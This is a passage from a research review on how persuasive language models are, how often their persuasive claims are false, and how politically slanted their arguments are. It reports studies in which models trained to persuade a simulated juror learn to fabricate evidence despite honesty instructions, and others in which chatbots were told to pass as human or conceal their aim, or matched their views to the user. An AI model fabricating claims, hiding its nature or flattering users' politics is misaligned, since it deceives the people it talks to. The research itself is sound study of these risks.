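Automated tests also give conflicting results, even when they compare only models. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published methods on the same 15 models, from small open-weight ones to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In some methods, the model has to persuade a simulated listener to support an opinion or eat less meat. In others, it has to plant a false belief or trick the listener into handing over money.

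The researchers compared the resulting rankings using Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. Rho averaged 0.25 across the eight methods that gave reliable results. Among the five most advanced models the average was zero, so the choice of method largely decided which of them looked most persuasive. Five methods based on honest persuasion agreed fairly well (0.56), while the three based on manipulation hardly agreed.

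Refusals explain part of this disagreement. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright to argue for a false claim, but in 64% of cases it corrected the claim instead. When it did argue as asked, it convinced the simulated listener 91% of the time, against a median of 63% for all the models. A low score can therefore mean that a model argues badly or declines to argue. Excluding direct refusals raised the average agreement only to 0.34, so other causes explain much of the disagreement.

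These tests had no human competitors or listeners, so they cannot show whether experts argue better, but they do show that it is risky to generalize from one task. The models' lead over debaters and canvassers is convincing for text conversations about policy and charity because the researchers measured changes in real people's opinions and donations, but it may not extend to other kinds of argument.

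### When people know a machine is arguing

In most of these comparisons, the researchers hid whether a person or a model was writing. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants in the 2026 experiments whether they were talking to a person. In the earlier test with consultants, the researchers told GPT-4 not to reveal that it was a language model and to try to pass as human.

Evidence is mixed on whether labelling arguments as AI-generated weakens them. Noels and colleagues cite work by Teigen and colleagues in which these labels could reduce the persuasive effect of political arguments, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research that found no such reduction. In the comparison with debaters, the models' effect was about 12.9 points, so a label would have to reduce it by more than a third to eliminate their lead of 4.6 points.

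Readers may not assume that an unlabelled text has a human author. After reading messages in the consultants experiment, participants chose the likely author from eight options. Those who had read only human messages named an AI model 25% of the time, slightly more often than participants overall. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who can no longer tell human from AI writing have become suspicious of all text. If so, an accurate label might have less effect than it would have had a few years ago, when fewer readers suspected a machine.

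### Relevance and the faults that remain

An argument can persuade without being relevant. In the library dispute, even the figure about lost teachers might change a resident's mind. A model that makes 37 claims in a conversation has many chances to persuade the listener, even if several of the claims are irrelevant. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why making more claims is more persuasive. The models' victory over the debaters is therefore weak evidence that each of the models' replies was relevant.

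Capable models now have little trouble staying on topic. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* tested single messages written by 24 models and by human researchers on nearly 26,000 US adults. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues' summary, larger models' advantage mostly disappeared once the analysis accounted for basic task completion, such as staying on topic. Smaller models were less persuasive partly because they strayed from the topic more often.

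Answering the particular thing someone wrote is harder for models, and the old complaint about this still applies, because the experts in Martone and colleagues' study had to cut stock phrases from the models' text. The evidence that models use fewer counterexamples comes from older models, GPT-4 and Alpaca (a small model of the same period), and newer ones may have improved.

Models also still don't reliably write to a requested length. Hackenburg and colleagues could not match their restricted models' messages to the debaters' length by instruction alone, because some models kept writing too much and others too little. They had to adjust the requested length every day until the averages matched. Long messages helped the models in a 14-minute private chat, but a reply to abuse on social media may have room for only two sentences.

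The debaters and canvassers were experts in policy and fundraising, not in answering hate. Their defeat therefore doesn't show how a current model would compare with an experienced counterspeaker at rebutting a particular stereotype in a short public reply.

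## How often persuasive models say false things, and whether persuasion makes it worse

In conversation, models persuade people largely by making many factual claims, so it matters whether those claims are true. Fact-checks of persuasive conversations have found errors in anywhere from almost none to nearly a third of the claims.

### A favourable case

For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 Turbo try to talk 2,190 Americans out of conspiracy theories they believed. Each participant first described a theory and their evidence for it. The model received this description and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the person to give up the theory. The two then exchanged three rounds of messages over about eight minutes.

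Belief fell by about 20%. In the first of two experiments, it fell 16.8 points more than in a control group that discussed a neutral topic, and the effect had not measurably faded two months later. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points.

A professional fact-checker examined all 128 claims in a set of example conversations covering the 11 main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true, one misleading and none false, and found no liberal or conservative bias in any of them.

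None of the 128 claims was false, but the sample is small. If the claims were independent random draws, this result would still be compatible with a false-claim rate of up to about 2.3%. They came from only a few conversations, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The task also made it easy to be accurate, since there is plenty of accurate material against most conspiracy theories. In 1.2% of cases, the participant named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. The conversations did not detectably reduce belief in these, although the estimate is very imprecise because there were so few cases.

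Costello and colleagues did not assume that other models would behave as well. They warned that if lies make arguments more compelling, a model with looser safeguards could be more persuasive than one with stricter safeguards. Political disputes are a harder test, because the evidence is often mixed and a model may have to argue either side.

### 466,769 claims about British politics

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in Science in December 2025, includes the largest fact-check of this kind. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers gave the model one of eight prompts at random. In one, they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they told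 it to use stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or offer plenty of facts and evidence (the "information prompt").

GPT-4o then extracted 466,769 checkable claims from more than 91,000 conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, a stricter cut-off than the 40 used in the later experiments on promoting conspiracy theories.

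To test the automated checker, Hackenburg and colleagues had two professional fact-checkers score 198 of the messages. The correlation between the human and automated scores was 0.84 (1 would be perfect), so the automated checker was good at telling more accurate messages from less accurate ones.

A correlation doesn't show whether the machine's scores were too low or too high overall, because taking ten points off every score would leave the correlation unchanged. The researchers also picked messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample. All 198 messages came from a single version of GPT-4o. Comparisons between prompts or models are therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

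The average claim scored 77, and 81% of claims counted as accurate. Larger models were more accurate among the open-weight models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, but not among commercial models. In one experiment, more than 30% of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were inaccurate, about the same as for a version of Llama 3.1 small enough to run on a laptop. GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older than GPT-4.5, had an error rate about 13 percentage points lower.

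The information prompt was the most persuasive of the eight. It changed opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the prompt that only asked the model to be persuasive. But it made the most persuasive models less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims with other prompts | Accurate claims with the information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
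| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

Nobody had asked these models to mislead. The information prompt also raised the number of claims GPT-4o made per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25. If we round these to 10 and 25, a listener would hear about 8 true claims and 2 false ones with the other prompts, and about 15 true and 10 false with the information prompt.

### What selection and training did to accuracy

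Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive without changing the prompt. One method used a reward model, a separate model trained to predict how much a reply will change the listener's opinion. The persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the listener saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. For the open-weight models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

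The other method was fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points, while persuasiveness hardly changed. A model can therefore become more accurate without becoming less persuasive, at least when its accuracy is fairly low to begin with.

The biggest change came from training that the researchers did not control. They compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they believed to be the same size. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, so the cause is unknown.

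To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to find the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, prompt, training and personal information about the listener. These conversations changed opinions by 15.9 points on average. They contained 22.5 checkable claims each, of which 30.0% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Multiplying gives the approximate number of false claims per conversation:

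- most persuasive setting: 22.5 × 0.300 ≈ 6.8
- average setting: 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9

The most persuasive setting thus produced about seven and a half times as many false claims. Much of the increase came from the larger number of claims, since 22.5 claims at the average error rate would include 3.6 false ones. The other three or so false claims came from the drop in accuracy.

### Do the false claims do the persuading?

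False claims may themselves persuade people, or they may only be a by-product of pushing models to make many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second explanation based on two tests, but neither is decisive.

In the first test, researchers told the largest Llama 3.1 model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary information prompt. Its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

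This is a weak test because the instruction barely changed the share of false claims. In a conversation with 20 claims, a rise of 2.5 percentage points adds only half a false claim on average. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Even if a false claim was twice as persuasive as a true one, replacing half a true claim with half a false one would add only about 0.15 points. The margin of error was about one point, so the experiment could not have detected this.

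The second test used all the experimental conditions. For each condition, the researchers related the average change in opinion to the average number of claims of both kinds:

change in opinion = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

If the total number of claims stays the same, one more inaccurate claim means one fewer accurate claim. The number c therefore measures how much more persuasive a claim is when it is false. It was not significantly above zero in any of the three experiments. If c were zero, false claims would persuade about as well as true ones, so they could still do harm. The effect of making more claims is also hard to separate from the effect of making more false ones, because conditions with more claims usually had more false claims.

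There is better evidence that the number of claims matters. When Hackenburg and colleagues later compared a model with expert debaters, limiting the model to human length and speed reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If the roughly 25 fewer claims it made explain the whole difference, each claim added about 0.17 points.

The psychologist Tom Stafford welcomed the 2025 results. In *Language models are persuasive*, he argues that models have no magic words and persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. Facts did work better than storytelling or moral appeals. But this is reassuring only if listeners can tell good evidence from bad, and there was no sign in the second test that they could.

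The figure of nearly seven false claims also comes from long conversations that people were paid to have. The UK's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, says it is unclear to what extent people would choose to have such conversations outside an experiment. But it wants accuracy to remain a priority as models become more persuasive.

### Training a prosecutor

The reward model in the 2025 study could only choose among replies a model had already written. Wei and colleagues applied stronger pressure by training the persuading model itself to increase a listener's belief.

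The study uses 1,221 criminal cases heard between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, each with a numbered list of evidence. A model playing the prosecutor has three turns to convince a juror, played by another model, that the defendant is guilty. The study counts it as a fabrication if the prosecutor presents a specific person, object, document, date or number that appears nowhere in the evidence or the charge. Fabrications are easy to spot because a checker needs only the case file, whereas checking a claim about rent control could require searching the whole web.

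Wei and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, as prosecutors on 1,121 cases and tested them on the other 100. One type of juror was neutral, and another was stubborn, starting out only 10% sure of the defendant's guilt. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised the stubborn juror's belief in guilt by 49 percentage points and Qwen3-8B raised it by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96%. Over the same period, fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six.

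The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. In one trial from before the First World War, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained Qwen3-4B cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a public house, neither of which was in the evidence.

Training against a harder audience led to more fabrication. Qwen3-4B fabricated evidence in 73% of cases after training against the neutral juror and in nearly all cases after training against the stubborn one. Both models also made up more on tasks they had not trained on, in which they played a seller who wants a buyer to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient, and Qwen3-8B's fabrications more than doubled.

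Wei and colleagues found that fabrication was linked to larger changes in belief, which seems to conflict with the tests on people. They used 8,800 trials and removed the average differences between cases, prompts and models, so that a strategy would not look effective just because it was common in easy cases.

The juror's instructions may explain the conflict. They said that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever it revealed was true, so an invented witness worked as well as a real one. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had no such guarantee, and people can doubt a surprising claim or ask for a source. The courtroom results clearly show what a model learns when its audience believes everything, but they are weak evidence about how well fabrication works on people.

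Qwen3.5-35B-A3B served as both the juror and the judge that counted fabrications. Human reviewers checked its verdicts on fabrications in 30 trials and agreed with 95% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. This is much better agreement than model judges have reached on the quality of counterspeech, probably because checking a claim against a list is a more definite task. However, none of the 30 trials came from the models trained on belief alone, whose fabrications had increased the most, so reviewers have not directly confirmed the rise from one to six.

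### Deception or hallucination

When a model acting as a prosecutor invents a witness, Wei and colleagues call it deception if the model recognises that the witness is not in the evidence and cites the witness anyway. If the model takes the witness to be real, it is hallucination. To separate the two, they collected fabrications made before, during and after training and asked the models whether each was true.

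One example is the 1804 trial of Francis Smith for murdering Thomas Millwood during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. The prosecutor had falsely claimed that "No one reported seeing a phantom on the night of January 3rd." In the direct version of the test, the model saw the case and its evidence and had to say whether this claim was true. In the other version, it saw the trial up to just before the prosecutor made the claim. The judge then interrupted with the same question, which the model had to answer truthfully for the court record.

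Both explanations were partly right, since models rejected some of their own fabrications and accepted others. Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, which suggests that they were more blatant. But as training went on, the models became worse at recognising any fixed set of fabrications.

Models accepted more fabrications when questioned mid-trial, but the direct questions are better evidence of hallucination because a model still playing the prosecutor may call a false statement true to stay in role, regardless of instructions. Even direct answers show only what a model can recognise when asked, not whether it made that check while writing.

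### What reduced the fabrications

Wei and colleagues tried remedies at several stages of training. The simplest was a prompt listing 31 acceptable strategies and 11 unacceptable ones. They also fine-tuned some models on 614 trials in which the prosecutor, either the model itself or OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.4-mini, had used only acceptable strategies. Finally, they added the penalty of 0.3 per unacceptable strategy to the reward. The table shows how far the average number of unacceptable strategies per trial fell.

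| Remedy | Measured | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt listing the strategies | Before reinforcement learning | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Prompt and the model's own honest examples | Before reinforcement learning | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Prompt and GPT-5.4-mini's honest examples | Before reinforcement learning | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| Prompt and penalty | After 200 steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and penalty | After 200 steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

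The first three reductions shrank once the models trained only on belief, but the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still behaved better than untreated ones.

The penalty remained more effective during training but limited how persuasive the models became. With only the prompt and penalty, training increased the gain in the juror's belief by 27.3% for Qwen3-4B and 26.0% for Qwen3-8B. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples raised these figures to 31.0% and 48.5%, compared with roughly 75% and 130% when the models were trained on belief alone. Good examples seem to help because they show a model effective honest arguments that it would otherwise have to discover by trial and error. With all three remedies, the small models struck about the same balance between persuasion and acceptable conduct as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

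These percentages probably overstate the fall in false claims. The 11 unacceptable strategies include coercion, such as threats or telling the juror what to believe, as well as fabrication and other distortions. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. The same judge assigned the penalties and measured the results, so the models may partly have learned to avoid what this judge flags. The researchers got similar results with a different model as the juror, but that doesn't rule out this problem.

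Wei and colleagues also tried training the models to distinguish true statements about the evidence from false ones, including genuine items with one detail altered. The models became almost perfect at this, yet used about as many unacceptable strategies as before. The penalty improved what the models said without making them much better at spotting fabrications. A developer who wants honest arguments therefore has to train for honest conduct directly.

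### Newer models

The models in the 2025 study date from May of that year or earlier, and later work suggests that neither of its main findings about the information prompt holds for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, failed to replicate the finding that the prompt makes models more persuasive. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people in the United States, on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants, and compared the same information prompt with a plain request to persuade.

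In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the information prompt made no clear difference overall. GPT-4.1 moved 17.1% of participants to its side with the plain prompt but 12.7% with the information prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well with either, at 18.5% and 19.2%. Across both experiments, Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt makes Claude and Grok models more persuasive and GPT models less persuasive. Someone who wants to persuade people with a GPT model may therefore have no reason to use the information prompt, which reduced accuracy the most in 2025.

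The finding that persuasive models make many false claims also looks less general. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave the information prompt to GPT-5.6 Terra and had it discuss 60 of the same British issues with 1,500 UK adults in July 2026. Its claims passed the accuracy threshold 95.7% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4o under the same prompt a year earlier. The model was still persuasive, as agreement rose by 12.6 points between the start and end of the conversation among participants who saw no disclosure. At GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate, a conversation with 22.5 claims would contain about one false claim instead of nearly seven.

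The result shows that a model can be both highly persuasive and mostly accurate on political questions, even when it isn't limited to arguing the side with most of the evidence. But the study tested only one model on one set of issues, so it cannot show that the problem has gone away. The researchers chose issues on which the earlier models had been especially persuasive, and they used only one prompt, so they could not test whether asking for information still lowers accuracy.

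The experiment mainly tested disclosures. A prominent label saying that the chatbot was AI made practically no difference, and the change among participants who saw it was 13.1 points. At least 98% of those who saw no label already knew it was AI. Among participants who also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim, the change was only 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

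The disclosure halved the effect of a chatbot whose claims were nearly all accurate, so it protects people against persuasion in general, not specifically against falsehood. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a drawback in this, since governments and other institutions might use chatbots to inform people. The disclosure also works only if the campaign describes its instructions honestly, which is why the researchers want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

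## Whether the arguments are politically or socially slanted

Slant can affect which side a model will argue for, how forcefully it argues, which facts it picks and how it describes groups of people. Readers may also miss a slant or see one in a fair text. Each of these needs its own test, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Why questionnaires say little about arguments

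Much of the early research tested models with political questionnaires such as the Political Compass, which turns agreement or disagreement with a list of statements into a position on an economic and a social axis. These tests usually place models on the left. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites one study that put 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. In another study, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

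People usually ask a chatbot for an essay or an explanation, which requires it to select both content and wording. They rarely ask it to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which models often took different positions on multiple-choice questions than in open-ended writing.

A model can look neutral on a questionnaire and still shift its readers' political views. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave the Political Compass test to a version of GPT-3.5 that they intended to be neutral. It scored as centrist and declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions. But when people chatted with it about little-known policies that liberals tend to support, such as multifamily housing, both Democrats and Republicans moved in a liberal direction. This shift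 doesn't necessarily show slant, because a fair description of an unfamiliar policy can also make it more attractive.

### The position a model takes by default

Röttger and colleagues studied what models write in ordinary use, starting from 1.77 million prompts typed by real users. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about" followed by the issue. Each issue also came in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable wording ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"), which makes 2.49 million possible prompts. They ran 636,000 of these on eight models available in November 2024. One of the eight, Llama-3.1-70B, sorted all the texts, including its own, into five positions, from wholly in favour to wholly against. It sometimes confused neighbouring positions but almost never mistook a text in favour for one against.

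When prompts were worded neutrally and didn't ask for a side, every model took the same position in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues. Sometimes that position was neutral, as on the ethics of abortion. But GPT-4o-mini was consistently favourable or unfavourable on 111 of the 212 issues. Few people would object to some of these positions, because 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies such as white supremacy. GPT-4o-mini also consistently supported gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, which are issues that divide Americans.

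A model's default position also affected how hard it argued on request. Models usually took the side they were given, but they often added points for the other side. The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote wholly favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote a wholly critical one when asked (correlation −0.65). Someone who wants the case against gender-inclusive language would therefore tend to get a more hedged essay than someone who wants the case for it.

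For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American voters, using one measure for both:

net support = share in favour − share against

Net support runs from −1 to 1. On average, the models' net support differed from that of Democratic voters by about 0.3 and from that of Republican voters by about 0.8. The models' positions didn't simply match those of Democrats, who were almost evenly split on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models' net support for it was clearly negative (between −0.51 and −0.47). The voter figures come from volunteers on a website, and 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

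Seven of the eight models were very similar. The exception was Qwen-2.5-72B, the largest Chinese model tested, which wrote mostly favourably about China's political system and almost never critically, while the others were more negative. Where a developer is based may therefore affect what its model writes.

### Matched requests and the companies' own tests

A more direct way to measure effort is to ask for both sides of the same issue. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from current US politics. The tasks included persuasive essays, analysis, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers for even-handedness. A pair scored low if, for example, one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other only bullet points.

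Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 66%. Outright refusals were rare, at 3% for Sonnet 4.5, 5% for Opus 4.1 and 9% for Llama 4.

Anthropic ran its own models with the Claude.ai system prompt, which tells them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. The company acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the results, so the five-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 may come partly from the prompt, although Gemini scored well without one.

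The result also depends on what the grader counts as helpful. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade 250 of the prompts, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A lenient grader can therefore miss bias in a model that argues for one side but politely avoids arguing for the other.

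OpenAI varied the tone of the question instead. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more bias. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
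- amplifying the user's view;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that;
- refusing without a good reason.

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Answers stayed close to neutral on calm questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts increased bias more than charged conservative prompts.

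OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. Because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one response in a thousand concerned a political question, up to a tenth of the political answers could be biased.

Both companies measured their own products, and each defined bias, designed the test and used its own model as the main grader. They also have a business reason to score well. Fortune (2025) reports that the Trump administration's new procurement rules and complaints about bias had become a risk for AI companies. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, and two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, which makes crude favouritism unlikely. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's estimate of bias in ordinary use in the same way,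 because it is based on private conversations.

Forum AI, which is separate from these companies, tested chatbots before the 2026 US midterm elections. The biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). This fits the earlier results for most models, but Grok's answers show that a leftward lean is not inevitable.

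The political evaluations mostly don't measure slant in how a text describes social groups. Neither company's criteria cover it. IssueBench comes a little closer, finding that GPT-4o-mini wrote very favourably about gender diversity and about helping the homeless, but a text can support helping homeless people and still portray them as helpless. Fisher and colleagues define one kind of bias as a change in a model's answer that depends only on which social group the prompt mentions. A test for it would keep the request the same and swap the group, for example by asking for a letter about teenagers who spend all day in the town library, then for one about homeless people who do the same.

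### An answer that depends on who is asking

Most of these tests assume that a model treats every user alike. Timoneda tested this assumption with 7,500 scripted conversations on six AI systems. Each invented user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked for a view on one of five topics, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models from different developers scored the answers, and Timoneda checked their scores against human coding.

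On abortion, the systems behaved very differently. GPT took a position for every user and matched it to the user's own. Google's Gemma took no position for anyone. Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude took a position for strongly conservative users 35% of the time and for almost nobody else, but it did not adopt their views. All six systems agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so even those that held back on politics can take sides.

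Claude's reluctance is compatible with the low refusal rates in Anthropic's test because the two tests used different requests. Anthropic mostly asked for help with arguments and analysis, while Timoneda asked for the system's own view and counted an answer without a position as a refusal. Anthropic wants Claude not to share an opinion on abortion, so declining to take a position is correct by that standard, though the exception for one group of users is harder to defend.

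A single bias score can hide slant that depends on the user's politics. A model that scores +1 with conservatives and −1 with liberals averages zero, although neither group received a neutral answer. Comparing two versions of Grok, Timoneda found that Grok 4.3 had stopped agreeing with liberals on abortion but still agreed with conservatives, while its average position stayed about the same. Answers can also depend on the language of the question. Timoneda cites research in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English.

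### What readers notice

Sean Westwood, Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer measured political slant by asking readers to judge it. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared them in pairs and made 180,126 judgements. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Readers found Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

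Readers from both parties saw a leftward slant, which makes it less likely that Republicans' own politics explain their ratings. The ratings don't show whether readers were reacting to the facts, the tone or the conclusion, and all the models date from May 2025 or earlier.

### Arguing for candidates in three countries

When a language model is assigned a side, the quality of its facts can depend on which side it is given, even if it argues equally hard for each. In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025, Lin, Pennycook, Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for randomly assigned candidates. The experiments covered Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in the 2024 US election, and the leading candidates in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot instructed to stay respectful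 and factual.

Among more than 2,300 participants in the United States, a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports shifts of about 10 points among opposition voters in the samples of 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. About a third of the effect remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study.

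Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than chatbots arguing for the left-leaning one. Vargiu and Nai describe the difference as substantial and consistent across models. Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Scientific American that the pro-Trump model stood out.

A language model checked the claims, but a slant in its verdicts is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers compared those verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers and also asked politically balanced groups of ordinary people to judge the claims, and the same pattern appeared. The pattern also held across countries and models, so it is unlikely that one odd model or one candidate produced the whole result.

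Rand suspects that the difference comes from the training data. In *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, Rand told 404 Media that other research has found people on the right share more inaccurate information online, so a model trained on the internet would absorb more false claims for that side. This is plausible but remains an inference, and testing it directly would require training similar models on different text. A chatbot promoting a candidate may also repeat the candidate's own claims, so the difference could partly reflect how accurate the candidates were.

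A model that complies equally with requests to argue either side can still produce worse arguments for one of them. A grader that compares only depth and effort would miss this, because an argument with invented figures can look as detailed as one with real figures.

### Whether slanted answers change people's views

The election experiments used models instructed to persuade. Fisher and colleagues studied something closer to ordinary use, in which people looked for information without knowing that their chatbot had a slant. They gave GPT-3.5 hidden instructions to answer as a liberal, as a conservative or neutrally, and 299 Americans each used one of the three versions for two tasks.

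In one task, people asked the chatbot about obscure policies and gave their opinion before and after. Democrats who talked to the conservative version moved further towards conservative-backed policies than those who talked to the neutral one. Their odds of a larger shift to the right were about 2.7 times as high (e^0.98, where 0.98 is the regression coefficient). On policies that liberals tend to support, the conservative version roughly quadrupled those odds in both parties. The liberal version made no difference on these policies, probably because the neutral version had already moved people to the left.

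In the other task, people acted as a mayor dividing money among four services and asked the chatbot for feedback. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats on average cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

These instructions probably made the slant stronger than it is in most chatbots by default. The evidence for default slant is weaker. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) reports a correlation between how strongly models' answers favoured Joe Biden and how far neutral voters moved during conversations before the 2024 election, but this does not establish that the slant caused the change.

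Noticing the slant did not seem to protect Fisher and colleagues' participants, but telling people about it in advance may help more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 talk with 2,144 Americans and try to correct an economic misconception each of them held. A short message stating that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced the model's persuasive effect by 28%. Most of the effect remained, so a warning only partly protects people from a slanted model, and it also makes a truthful model less persuasive.

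### What an instruction to be neutral does

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to be neutral. When Westwood and colleagues added this request to the prompt, readers perceived significantly less leftward slant, and Republicans noticed the largest improvement. Users were also more satisfied with the answers. The researchers measured perceptions of slant, so their result doesn't show whether the model chose its facts more fairly.

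Under Anthropic's policy, its model Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions, use neutral terms and, on request, make the best case for most viewpoints in words their supporters would accept. Anthropic puts these instructions in the system prompt and also trains Claude to follow them by rewarding answers that fit a list of traits, one of which is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as liberal or conservative. The company has found that the system prompt can make a substantial difference, but warns that Claude may still depart from it. Companies that build products on Claude don't have to follow the policy and can give Claude a political slant, within Anthropic's rules on use.

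OpenAI likewise wants ChatGPT to be objective by default but lets users adjust it. In *Intellectual freedom by design*, the company promises that these adjustments change the tone of an answer but not the facts.

Presenting both sides may also reduce a chatbot's influence. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people each discussed a topic with a chatbot that either gave a balanced view, always disagreed with them or always agreed. Nine of the 29 people with the balanced chatbot changed their opinion, compared with 16 of the 27 whose chatbot disagreed. The groups were small, and every group had a conversation, so it is unclear how many people would have changed their minds without one.

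Researchers disagree about whether adding opposing views always improves an argument. Anthropic records how often a model acknowledges opposing views, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, in 46% of its answers. Röttger and colleagues treat this as a mild distortion when a user has asked for one side only. A debater preparing a speech against rent control, for example, could reasonably object to a paragraph in its favour. Adding such paragraphs becomes political slant if a debater defending rent control gets no opposing paragraph, so a count of caveats means little unless it is compared between the two sides.

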